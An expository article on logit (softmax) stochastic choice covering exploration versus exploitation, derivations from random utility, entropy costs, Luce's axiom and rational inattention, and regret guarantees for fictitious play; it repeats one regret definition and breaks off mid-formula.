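# Logit and quantal response choice in learning: how noisy choosers experiment, and whether their play settles

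## What is a stochastic choice rule, and what does it have to do with experimenting?

A stochastic choice rule turns the estimated payoff of each action into a probability of choosing it. It gives every action some chance of being chosen, and better-looking actions a larger chance. The best-known such rule is logit choice, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of a constant times its estimated payoff. Economists use it to describe people who do not always pick what is best for them. Computer scientists use the same formula, called softmax or Boltzmann exploration, to make a learning program try actions other than the one that currently looks best.

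Both uses involve a player who repeats a decision with uncertain payoffs. An action is one of the player's options, and its payoff is a number measuring what the player gets from it. Because payoffs vary from round to round, the player works from a payoff estimate for each action, usually the average of its payoffs so far.

A player who always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose one action gives 0.5 every time, while another gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The player tries each once. With probability 0.4 the second action gives 0, so its estimate is 0 and the player never tries it again. The player then loses an average of 0.1 a round forever, because only trying the second action again could correct the estimate. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar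 problem in one of its proofs.

Trying other actions avoids the trap, but each try of a worse action lowers the learner's current payoff. Learning theorists call this the trade-off between exploration (trying actions to learn their payoffs) and exploitation (using what one has learned). Pure exploration fails too. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that a learner who acts at random cannot benefit from its discoveries until it has finished learning, which may never happen.

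### Other players, and what a player gets to see

The payoff of an action often depends on what other people do, which makes the decision a game. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) uses a small congestion game in which two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 always gives a payoff of 0.5. Location 1 gives V − p, where V is a fixed number and p is the probability that the other player goes there too. If V is 1.2 and p is 0.4, location 1 gives 0.8 and is the better choice. If p is 0.9 instead, location 1 gives 0.3 and location 2 is better.

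A best response is the action, or mix of actions, with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. So location 1 is the best response to p = 0.4 and location 2 to p = 0.9. At p = 0.7 both locations pay 0.5, and either of them, or any mixture, is a best response. A mixed strategy is such a mixture: a list of probabilities, one for each action. If both players go to location 1 with probability 0.7, neither can gain by changing. They are then in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. (This game has other equilibria as well, in which one player always takes location 1 and the other always takes location 2.)

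Such mixtures can arise without any player randomizing. In a large population of players who meet at random, 70% might always go to location 1 and 30% never go there. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) similarly notes that a player who believes opponents play left two-thirds of the time may be facing a population in which two-thirds always play left. The population state lists the share of the population playing each action, and much of the theory is about how these shares change over time.

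What a player can learn depends on what they see after each round. Under full feedback, the player learns the payoff that every action would have given, like a driver who hears a traffic report for both roads. Under bandit feedback, the player learns only the payoff of the action they chose, like a driver who knows only how long this morning's journey took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the bandit problem as a loop in which the learner picks an action, the environment draws a random reward for it, and the learner sees only that reward.

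Whether players need to experiment depends on what they know and observe. Fudenberg and Levine treat separately the settings in which players know their own payoffs and observe their opponents' actions. In those settings, a player can work out what each action would have earned without trying it. Randomizing may still help, for instance against an opponent who would exploit a predictable pattern, but the player isn't doing it to learn what actions earn.

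### Exact maximisation, epsilon-greedy and logit

Suppose a player has three actions with estimated payoffs 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Exact maximisation means taking the first action every time. Epsilon-greedy choice means taking a uniformly random action with some fixed small probability ε (epsilon), and the best-looking action otherwise. Logit choice spreads the probabilities according to the estimates. Writing u₁, …, uₙ for the estimates, the probability of action i is

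pᵢ = exp(β uᵢ) / [exp(β u₁) + … + exp(β uₙ)]

The precision β sets how sharply choice responds to payoff differences. Its inverse, 1/β, is the noise level, which computer scientists usually call the temperature. At β = 5 the three exponentials are exp(5) ≈ 148.4, exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(0) = 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 204, gives choice probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

| Rule | Estimate 1.0 | Estimate 0.8 | Estimate 0 |
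|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Logit, β = 0.1 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.314 |
| Logit, β = 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Logit, β = 50 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

With β near 0, the player chooses almost uniformly. At β = 50, the player is for practical purposes an exact maximiser. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, state that logit choice approaches maximisation as the noise level goes to zero and becomes uniform as the noise level grows without bound.

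Epsilon-greedy gives the near-best action and the bad one the same probability, 0.033, while logit gives the near-best action a much higher probability than the bad one. If ε is raised to about 0.41, the epsilon-greedy player departs from the best-looking action in 27% of rounds, as often as the logit player with β = 5. Half of the epsilon-greedy player's departures are then to the bad action, whose estimate is 0, compared with about one in 55 of the logit player's. Based on the estimates, the epsilon-greedy player loses an average of 0.16 per round and the logit player 0.06.

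Under this formula, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β(uᵢ − uⱼ)), so it depends only on β and the gap between their estimates. *Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example with a noise level of 1 and a gap of 2, where the worse action is chosen about 14% as often as the better one. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the probabilities, as Hofbauer and Sandholm note, but multiplying every payoff does. If the player counts in pence instead of pounds, the gaps grow a hundredfold, and β has to shrink a hundredfold to keep behaviour the same. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the payoffs, and estimates of β from experiments with different stakes can't be compared directly.

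In a game, a player's estimates depend on what other players do, so the smoothness of the logit formula matters. In the two-location example, when the other player's probability of going to location 1 rises from 0.69 to 0.71, the best response jumps from always going there to never going there. A logit player with β = 5 goes there with probability 0.51 before the change and 0.49 after it. Game theorists call a smooth version of the best response, in which every action keeps positive probability, a perturbed best response. Hofbauer and Sandholm see the jump in the exact best response as a reason to doubt it as a model of learning, because a tiny change in a player's beliefs can completely change what the player does, and behaviour may never settle on a mixed equilibrium even when beliefs do.

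### Error, experiment or variety

The formula gives probabilities but doesn't explain why anyone's choice should be random. Researchers have interpreted the randomness as error, as deliberate experimentation, and as variation among people or in their tastes.

On the error reading, players want the best action and sometimes miss it. Psychologists have long found that people who compare two lines or two lights make more mistakes when the two are nearly alike, and Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, describe the same pattern in choices between lotteries. Logit choice has this pattern built in, since players mistakenly choose the action that is only 0.2 worse far more often than the one that is 1.0 worse. Goeree and colleagues also stress that players are more likely to make an error when they lose less by it.

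On the second reading, the player randomizes on purpose. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, argue that a player who departs from the best-looking action need not be irrational, because information about untried choices is itself valuable. They represent that value by adding an entropy term to the player's payoff, where entropy measures how evenly the choice probabilities are spread. The argument is natural, but the entropy term is a rough stand-in for information, because it rewards spreading one's choices just as much when the player already knows every payoff exactly.

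People may also randomize deliberately for reasons unrelated to learning. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), a decision theory paper, examines the possibility that people vary their choices because they want to, as when someone prefers a coin toss to either option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran three experiments to test this explanation against the alternative that the variation is error. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between the two lotteries in each pair and, in a separate task, could mix the two explicitly at no cost. Their repeated choices were least consistent when they were close to indifferent, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the proportions in those choices matched the mixtures participants picked explicitly. In the second, halving all the prizes in some pairs narrowed the differences between the lotteries, and participants chose a coin toss more often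 for those pairs. In the third, when a coin toss cost money, participants chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

When people choose inconsistently between lotteries, the cause is mostly noise near indifference and only slightly a taste for mixing. That is good evidence against the coin-toss version of deliberate randomness. We can infer much less from it about experimenting, because players have little to learn by repeating a choice between lotteries.

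Economists more commonly interpret the randomness as variation. In the random utility model, which Hofbauer and Sandholm use, each action has a base payoff plus a random amount that the player sees and the researcher does not. The commuter who takes the slower road today may have an errand on the way. Nobody makes a mistake, and the probabilities describe only what an outsider can predict. With a suitable distribution for the random amounts, this model yields exactly the logit formula. The variation can also be between people. If 73% of a crowd always takes the first action and 27% always takes the second, the crowd's choices look like those of a logit chooser.

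The readings predict different behavior. If the variation in choices is error, it should fall when the stakes rise. If it is experimentation, it should fade as the player learns the payoffs, and a player with full feedback has no need to experiment. If it comes from settled differences between people, it should persist whatever anyone learns, and each person's own choices should look perfectly consistent. The readings also differ in their effect on payoffs, since an error lowers the player's payoff, an experiment gives up payoff in the hope of getting it back, and a choice that follows a private taste loses nothing.

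### Estimates without their uncertainty

When a player uses logit choice to experiment, the probability of each action depends only on the estimated payoffs, not on how well the player knows them. An action with an estimated payoff of 0.8 gets the same probability, 0.27, whether that estimate comes from one lucky try or a thousand tries, even though another try would teach the player a great deal in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues identify this as the crucial shortcoming of the rule. Epsilon-greedy shares it, and *MaxInfoRL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), calls both kinds of exploration "undirected".

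Logit concentrates its experiments on the actions that look better, which gives a higher payoff when the estimates are right but delays correction when they are wrong. Suppose the third action is really the best of the three and its estimate is 0 only because of bad luck. The logit player with β = 5 tries it about once in 200 rounds, while the epsilon-greedy player with ε = 0.41 tries it about once in seven.

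Other methods take into account how little the player knows about each action, which gives barely tried actions a real chance. *Exploration and Exploitation* describes one that adds a bonus to each estimate, larger the less often the player has tried the action, and then takes the action with the highest total, its "upper confidence bound". Another, Thompson sampling, draws a random value for each action from the range in which its true average plausibly lies, and takes the action with the highest draw. Accounting for this uncertainty matters less under full feedback, because every estimate then rests on equally many observations.

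Whether logit choice is a good way to learn therefore depends on what the learner sees and on how much payoff the rule gives up compared with the best fixed action. When everyone in a game chooses this way, a second question is whether their play settles down, and if so, where. Each player's experiments change the payoffs that the others are trying to estimate, and Leonardos and Piliouras show that this can leave the players much better or much worse off.

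## Where does the logit formula come from?

Economists and psychologists have reached the logit formula by at least four routes. It can describe a player who adds a random shock to each payoff and picks the option with the highest total, or one who must give up some payoff to choose more precisely. It can also describe a player whose relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu, or one for whom learning every payoff exactly takes too much effort. These accounts differ on why choice is noisy and on what happens when the menu grows.

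Train (2012) recounts in the textbook chapter *Logit* that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce first derived the formula in 1959, from an assumption about choice probabilities alone. Marley later derived it from random shocks, and the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974. The derivation from shocks is the usual one in economics and the easiest to start with.

### Random shocks to payoffs

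Write εᵢ for the random shock to action i in the random utility model, so that the player takes the action with the highest uᵢ + εᵢ. To get logit choice, let the shocks be independent draws from the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that a shock falls below x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−βx − γ)).

The constant γ ≈ 0.577 is there only to make the average shock zero. The shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, which is about 0.26 at β = 5. In the earlier example, with estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, that is a little more than the gap between the two better actions, so the action at 0.8 often overtakes the one at 1.0, while the action at 0 almost never does.

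To find the probability of action i, hold its shock at some value x. Action i then beats action j if εⱼ is less than x + uᵢ − uⱼ, which happens with probability F(x + uᵢ − uⱼ). Because the shocks are independent, the probability that i beats every other action is the product of these terms. What remains is to average that product over all values of x, weighting each value by its density. The substitution z = exp(−βx − γ) makes this easy. Each term of the product becomes exp(−z exp(β(uⱼ − uᵢ))), the density contributes exp(−z), and multiplying the exponentials adds up their exponents:

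pᵢ = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z Sᵢ) dz = 1/Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = exp(β(u₁ − uᵢ)) + … + exp(β(uₙ − uᵢ)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/Sᵢ by exp(βuᵢ) gives the logit formula.

The algebra is simple because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is itself a Gumbel variable. A choice among ten actions therefore reduces to a choice between action i and the best of the other nine. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) uses this property in a slightly different proof.

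The weak point of the derivation is that it assumes this shock distribution for convenience. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, observe that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should follow it. This matters because, by McFadden's converse, independent shocks with another distribution do not yield logit.

Most economists treat the shock as a real part of the payoff, like the commuter's errand, but the same equations describe a player who misjudges each payoff by a random amount. Both players have the same choice probabilities, so a researcher can't use those probabilities to tell them apart.

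### A cost for choosing precisely

Now suppose there are no shocks. The player directly picks a list of probabilities y = (y₁, …, yₙ) and receives the expected payoff minus a cost:

y₁u₁ + … + yₙuₙ − (1/β)(y₁ ln y₁ + … + yₙ ln yₙ).

The sum of the y ln y terms is the negative of entropy. It equals 0 when the player takes one action for certain and −ln n when all n actions are equally likely, so certainty is the most expensive choice and uniform randomness the cheapest. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each yᵢ to zero:

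uᵢ − (1/β)(ln yᵢ + 1) − μ = 0, so yᵢ = exp(βuᵢ) × exp(−βμ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every action, and the probabilities must sum to one, so yᵢ is exp(βuᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms, which is the logit formula again. Every action has positive probability because the marginal benefit of raising an action's probability is infinite at zero.

At β = 5, a player with estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 earns an expected payoff of 0.942 from the logit probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.610, and dividing it by β adds 0.122, for a total of 1.064. Always taking the best action would give a total of 1. The player gives up 0.058 of expected payoff in return for not having to be so precise.

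The cost has more than one interpretation. Some theorists cited by Matějka and McKay imagine a player with a trembling hand who must make an effort to steady it, which fits the view of noise as error. Leonardos and Piliouras, as described in the previous section, use the same entropy term to represent the value of exploring. It could equally represent a liking for variety. The mathematics is the same under all three interpretations, and the entropy form is as much an assumption here as the Gumbel distribution was in the shock model.

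### How shocks and costs are related

A player with the same three estimates and Gumbel shocks also gets an average best total payoff of 1.064. In both models the value is (1/β) ln[exp(βu₁) + … + exp(βuₙ)].

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that a link of this kind also exists for shock distributions other than the one behind logit. If the shocks have a density that is positive everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, there is a cost function V such that the choice probabilities are the y that maximises expected payoff minus V(y). The shocks can be normal or Gumbel, independent or correlated.

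Their proof starts from a symmetry. If the payoff of action j rises slightly, j takes from i the cases in which the two were tied for best. If the payoff of i rises by the same amount instead, i takes those same cases from j. So the effect of uⱼ on the probability of i equals the effect of uᵢ on the probability of j. Because of this symmetry, the choice probabilities are the slopes of a single function W(u), which is the average best total payoff. W is convex, and the cost comes from it by an operation called the Legendre transform:

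V(y) = the maximum over u of [y₁u₁ + … + yₙuₙ − W(u)].

The slopes of V and W are inverse functions of each other. A player who maximises payoff minus V sets the slopes of V equal to the payoffs, apart from a constant common to all actions, and inverting those slopes gives back the original choice probabilities. For Gumbel shocks, V is the entropy cost. The theorem helps prove that noisy learning settles down in certain games, because it replaces the random shocks with a fixed function.

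The converse of the theorem is false, so models with a cost cover more behaviour than models with shocks. Hofbauer and Sandholm considered the cost V(y) = −(ln y₁ + … + ln yₙ), which leads the player to choose action i with probability 1/(c − uᵢ), where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With four or more actions, no distribution of shocks reproduces this behaviour. Under any shock model, raising the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i, and this effect must weaken when the payoff of a third action k rises, because k is now the best action in some of the cases where i and j used to tie for best. Under the logarithmic cost, the effect can strengthen instead. This happens when i, j and k are all unlikely, for instance when each has probability 0.02 and a fourth action has 0.94. It cannot happen with only three actions, because their probabilities have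 to sum to one.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also showed that logit is the only rule of a simple and popular form that fits either model. In rules of this form, the player gives each action a weight w(uᵢ) that increases with its payoff, and chooses it with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The symmetry between i and j forces the proportional growth rate of w to be the same at every payoff, and only an exponential function has a constant proportional growth rate.

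With other weights, choice probabilities depend on the level of payoffs as well as the gaps between them. For example, if the probabilities were proportional to payoffs, payoffs of 1 and 2 would give 1/3 and 2/3. Adding 10 to both payoffs would give 0.48 and 0.52, although the gap is the same. Neither a shock nor a cost of the kind above could produce that change.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce derived the formula from assumptions about how a person's choices from different menus fit together, without using shocks or costs. He assumed that each action in a pair has some chance of being chosen, and that choosing action a from a large menu A is as likely as first narrowing A down to a smaller menu B that contains a, and then choosing a from B. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, note that this is equivalent to requiring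 the ratio of the probabilities of a and b to be the same whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The formula follows quickly. Pick any action z as a benchmark, and let w(a) be the odds of a against z when they are the only two options. By independence the odds are still w(a) in every menu that contains both, so the probability of a is w(a) times the probability of z. Since all the probabilities sum to one, the probability of z is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, and therefore

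p(a, A) = w(a) / (sum of w(b) over all b in A).

If z is not on the menu, one can add it and take it away again without changing the odds among the other actions.

Luce's axiom alone doesn't give logit choice in the sense used so far, because it doesn't connect the weights with payoffs. One can always write the weights as exponentials, since every positive number is the exponential of something, but a rule that chooses in proportion to payoffs also satisfies the axiom. Logit choice needs a further assumption that makes an action's weight proportional to exp(βu), and the uniqueness result above supplies one. If the weights depend on payoffs and either shocks or a cost generated the choices, the weights must be exponential in payoffs.

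Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the logit formula from assumptions about how people choose under deadlines. They assume that Luce's axiom holds at each deadline, and that if a wins against b more often than c wins against d under one deadline, the same is true under every other. Together with a mild continuity condition, these assumptions hold exactly when choices follow the logit formula, with a utility for each option that is the same at every deadline and a precision β(t) that depends only on the time t. An experimenter can measure β(t) up to a constant factor, since it is proportional to the logarithm of the odds between two fixed options. Errors become rarer with time exactly when β(t) rises with t.

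The utility in this result is inferred from the choices themselves, so it need not be proportional to money or any other payoff the experimenter controls. But the result does make logit testable. If a longer deadline reverses which of two comparisons is clearer to a person, the model fails for that person no matter what utilities we assign. Luce's axiom by itself doesn't explain what causes the noise.

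### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu criticized the independence assumption in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In the best-known version of his example, a traveller is indifferent between a red bus and a train and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one, and the traveller doesn't care about colour. Under independence, the odds of the red bus against the train stay at one to one. The odds of the blue bus against the train are also one to one, so each of the three options has probability 1/3. Common sense suggests that the train should keep its probability of 1/2 and each bus should have 1/4.

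Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a variant in which the traveller picks the bus 60% of the time when choosing between one bus and the train. With the train and buses in three colours available, a traveller who ignores colour would still take the train 40% of the time, and each bus 20%. The logit formula gives the train 18% and each bus 27%.

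The fault comes from treating the shocks as independent. Each bus gets its own draw, so three buses give three chances of a high draw, even though whatever makes the traveller like the red bus today should make the blue bus equally attractive. The same problem affects a learner whose list of actions contains duplicates. If the action with an estimate of 0.8 appears twice under different names, the logit player with β = 5 takes the best action 57% of the time instead of 73%, though no payoff has changed.

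Independence is useful in practice because, as Heckman points out, a researcher can estimate from existing goods how much people value each characteristic, then use the formula to predict the share of a good that nobody sells yet. The prediction is unreliable only when the new good closely resembles an old one. The replies to Debreu are meant to keep most of this convenience while letting some actions be more alike than others.

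Nested logit sorts the actions into groups. The player makes a noisy choice between groups and a noisy choice within the group, and the two choices can have different precisions. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, works out the case of a car against two equally good buses. The car's share is

1 / (1 + 2ʳ),

where r is the precision of the choice between groups divided by the precision of the choice between the buses. If r = 1, the model is plain logit and the car gets 1/3. At r = 0.5 it gets 0.41, and as r approaches 0 it gets 1/2. Heckman shows that if the added option is very similar to an old one but somewhat worse, it drops out and the other shares stay where they were. The price is that the researcher has to say beforehand which actions belong together. In EPFL's *Nested logit models*, each action belongs to exactly one group, which is awkward for an action that resembles two different ones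 in different ways.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, replaced Gumbel shocks with normally distributed ones that can be correlated across actions. The improvement comes from the correlation, not from the normal distribution. If travellers differ only in how much they value speed and comfort, two buses with the same characteristics always tie, and adding the second leaves the train's share unchanged. If travellers all have the same tastes and the shocks are independent, the train loses share just as it does under logit. Heckman works through both cases and adds that the model becomes hard to compute with many actions, because each probability is an integral over many dimensions.

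Under the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, the player first chooses an attribute by a formula like Luce's, then chooses among the options that have it. In the example of the three buses and the train, if "bus" has a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2, the player chooses "bus" with probability 0.6 and splits that evenly over the colours. Each bus then has a probability of 0.2, and the train's probability stays at 0.4.

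The rule also applies when options partly overlap. Suppose one airline flies to two equally attractive destinations, while two others fly to one each. Against either small airline alone, the large one is chosen with probability 3/4, because it is the only way to reach one destination and gets half the traffic to the other. Against both, it is chosen with probability 1/2. Any rule that satisfies Luce's axiom and gives 3/4 in each pair must give 3/5 in the three-way choice. The attributes are whatever the chooser treats as relevant, and the researcher has to infer them from choices. Every attribute rule is still a random utility model, so this reply drops the assumption that the shocks are independent but keeps the idea that choosers maximise a total payoff.

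### Costly information

Matějka and McKay start from a player who does not know the payoffs but can study them before choosing, as a firm can interview candidates before hiring one. Study lowers the player's payoff by 1/β for each unit by which it reduces the uncertainty in the player's prior beliefs about the payoffs. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, applied to these beliefs rather than to the player's own choices. One justification for this deduction is that it is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions needed to get the information. The player may ask about anything, in any detail. Economists call such a player rationally inattentive.

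It never pays to collect two different pieces of information that lead to the same action, because the player would pay for a distinction and not use it. Each action therefore goes with one message, and the whole problem reduces to choosing pᵢ(v), the probability of taking action i when the true payoffs are v. Write qᵢ for the average of pᵢ(v) over everything the player thinks possible. The cost of information is then 1/β times the average of the p ln p terms minus the q ln q terms. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ(v) to zero gives

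vᵢ − (1/β)(ln pᵢ(v) − ln qᵢ) − μ(v) = 0, so pᵢ(v) = qᵢ exp(βvᵢ) / [q₁ exp(βv₁) + … + qₙ exp(βvₙ)].

The only change from the entropy-cost derivation is the term ln qᵢ. It works like a bonus of (1/β) ln qᵢ added to the payoff of action i, which favours actions that looked good before any study. At β = 5, an action that is twice as likely as another beforehand has a payoff advantage of about 0.14. The harder information is to get, the more the player relies on prior beliefs. If the actions all look alike beforehand, every qᵢ is 1/n and the formula becomes plain logit.

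The qᵢ must be solved for along with the choice probabilities, because they must equal the averages of the probabilities they help determine. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses this condition to compute choice probabilities without solving for what the player learns. That paper and *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) are part of recent work that combines costly information with random utility, so that both tastes and ignorance can contribute to the noise.

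Some of the qᵢ can be zero, and then the player never takes those actions, however good they turn out to be. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a train has a guaranteed payoff of 1/2, and each of two buses is fast (payoff 1) or slow (payoff 0) with equal probability. If the buses are always fast or slow together, the player treats them as one option and takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, which is the intuitive answer to Debreu's example. If exactly one bus is fast each time, the player learns only about which one it is and never takes the train. With 1/β = 0.4, the player ignores the train once the correlation between the buses falls below about −0.3, even though at that correlation both buses are slow, and the train would be best, about 17% of the time.

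Adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose a safe action always pays 1/2, while a risky one pays 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. Learning the state is not worth the effort, so the player always takes the safe action. Now add a third action that pays a large amount in the likely state and loses as much in the unlikely one. Learning the state becomes worthwhile, and a player who learns that the unlikely state has occurred is better off taking the risky action, which was never chosen before. This cannot happen in a random utility model, where a new option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

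*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) proves that rational inattention and additive random utility models are equivalent once one allows a wider family of information costs, one that covers probit and nested logit. This is compatible with the previous result because the equivalence holds for a given menu and given prior beliefs. The bonuses are then fixed numbers, which one can fold into the payoffs of an ordinary random utility model. When the menu changes, the bonuses change too, so a model with fixed payoffs cannot account for the resulting choices.

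### Noise in the brain

Rational inattention supports the view of noise as error, though as error that the player could reduce with more attention but chooses not to. Woodford (2014), in *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice*, gives several general reasons to attribute noise to error rather than changing tastes. People often reverse a choice within minutes, which is fast for a preference to change. Their answers vary just as much when they judge which of two tones is louder, where tastes play no part. They also decide faster when their choices are more consistent, whereas a change in tastes alone would give them no reason to be slower when the options were close.

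Psychologists commonly use the drift-diffusion model for this link between speed and consistency. Evidence for one option over another builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, and the person decides when it reaches a threshold on either side. If the values are v(a) and v(b), the threshold is β, and the noise has a standard size, the person chooses a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(v(a) − v(b)))), which is the logit formula for two actions. The precision β is how much evidence the person requires before deciding, so a higher β makes choices slower as well as more accurate.

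Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended this to longer menus. Their simulated chooser holds one option as the current favourite, picks a challenger, compares the two by drift-diffusion, keeps the winner, and repeats until time runs out. Pairs that are quick to compare come up more often. In the long run, each option is the favourite with exactly its logit probability. This is because a replaces b, when b is the favourite, at exp(β(v(a) − v(b))) times the rate at which b replaces a when a is the favourite. Switches in the two directions therefore balance only if a is the favourite more often than b by that same factor.

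A real chooser has seconds, not the long run, so they simulated 10,000 choices among eight snacks with evenly spaced values, using thresholds from earlier laboratory data. With four seconds to choose, the threshold was 0.849 and the chooser made 18 comparisons on average. With twelve seconds, the threshold was 1.442 and the average was 32 comparisons. Both sets of simulated shares were indistinguishable from the logit formula, which gives the best snack 57% at four seconds and 76% at twelve. The simulation shows that the process is quick enough to produce logit choice, but not that people use it. Woodford reports that another model, in which the brain uses limited processing capacity as well as it can, fits data on choices and response times better than either drift-diffusion or rational inattention.

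None of these derivations starts from the value of information to someone who will face the same choice again. The distribution of Gumbel shocks and the entropy cost are the same in every round. Luce's axiom compares choices across menus and does not involve time, and the deadlines of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues limit the seconds spent thinking about one choice. The rationally inattentive player values information but gets it by studying before a single decision, and has no use for what the payoff reveals because no later decision depends on it.

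## Does choosing at random protect a learner who sees every payoff?

A learner with full feedback doesn't need to experiment, but it can still have a good reason to choose at random. If it always takes the action that looks best, other players may be able to predict its choices, and in some games a predictable player loses every round.

### Losing to an opponent who alternates

Fictitious play is the simplest way to learn from full feedback. The learner treats the share of past rounds in which the opponent took each action as the probability of that action, and plays a best response. G. W. Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way for computers to find equilibria, according to Roughgarden's *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2017). The learner always chooses the action with the highest average payoff over past rounds, because the average an action would have earned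 equals its expected payoff against the opponent's past frequencies.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The learner gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) describes a learner that starts as if it had already seen a third of a head and two thirds of a tail, then plays an opponent who alternates between heads and tails.

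| Round | Heads counted so far | Tails counted so far | Learner plays | Opponent plays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Tails | Heads | 0 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | Heads | Tails | 0 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | Tails | Heads | 0 |
| 4 | 7/3 | 5/3 | Heads | Tails | 0 |

This goes on forever. The learner never wins, although always playing heads would have won half the rounds, so its average regret is 1/2.

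The opponent in this example is only lucky with the timing, but an opponent who knows the learner's rule can do the same to any deterministic rule, as Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency*. The opponent works out the learner's next choice and shows the other side of the coin, so the learner earns nothing in T rounds. One of the two sides must have come up at least T/2 times, so always choosing that side would have earned at least T/2.

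A learner who tosses a fair coin each round wins half the time on average, even if the opponent knows this. But it wins only half the time against someone who shows heads in 80% of rounds, when always playing heads would have won 80%. The learner needs a rule that responds to how often the opponent plays each side without becoming predictable.

Fictitious play fails less often than the example might suggest. Monderer, Samet and Sela conclude in *Belief Affirming* that players who use it will normally earn what their beliefs led them to expect. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, find that it does nearly as well as the best fixed action as long as it rarely switches between actions, but in the table it switches every round.

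### Universal consistency

Write xᵢ(t) for what action i would have paid in round t, and a(t) for the action the learner actually took. The average regret after T rounds is

Let x_k(t) be the payoff to action k in round t, and let a(t) be the action the learner chooses in that round. The learner's average regret after T rounds is the largest total payoff that any single action would have earned, minus the learner's own total, divided by T: (1/T) × [max_k (x_k(1) + … + x_k(T)) − (x_{a(1)}(1) + … + x_{a(T)}(T))].

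A rule is universally consistent if, whatever the opponents do, its average regret ends up at zero or below with probability one, and ε-consistent if it ends up no higher than ε. The opponents may know the learner's rule and all its past actions, but not the outcome of its current random draw.

The idea comes from the statistician James Hannan, whose 1957 strategy was a smoothed best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past play (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*). He compared the player's total payoff with that of the best simple strategy for someone who knew in advance how often the opponent would make each choice (Chen 1997, *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*). The average gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds (Gilliland 1966 thesis, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite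 Decision Problems*). David Blackwell proved a similar result by another method at about the same time. Few people noticed Hannan's paper, perhaps because he wrote cryptically, and computer scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s.

The best fixed action is a modest standard, but a learner can't expect to match the best sequence of actions. Roughgarden shows why with an example in which a coin toss decides each round which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0. Over T rounds, the best sequence earns T, while every learner earns T/2 on average.

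Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1995 that logit choice meets Hannan's standard almost exactly. Their rule, which they call cautious fictitious play, applies the logit formula to each action's expected payoff against the opponent's historical frequencies. Whatever the opponents do, the learner earns nearly the best payoff it could have had against those frequencies. It is also guaranteed nearly its minmax payoff, the most a player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent (1/2 in matching pennies), because the best response to any frequencies earns at least that much.

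### A bound on the regret

Computer scientists proved an exact version of this guarantee for logit choice applied to total payoffs instead of averages, a rule they call exponential weights. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives the standard treatment, for a learner with n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1.

Let Uᵢ(t) be the total that action i would have paid in rounds 1 to t. In round t the learner takes action i with probability

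pᵢ(t) = exp(β Uᵢ(t − 1)) / W(t − 1),

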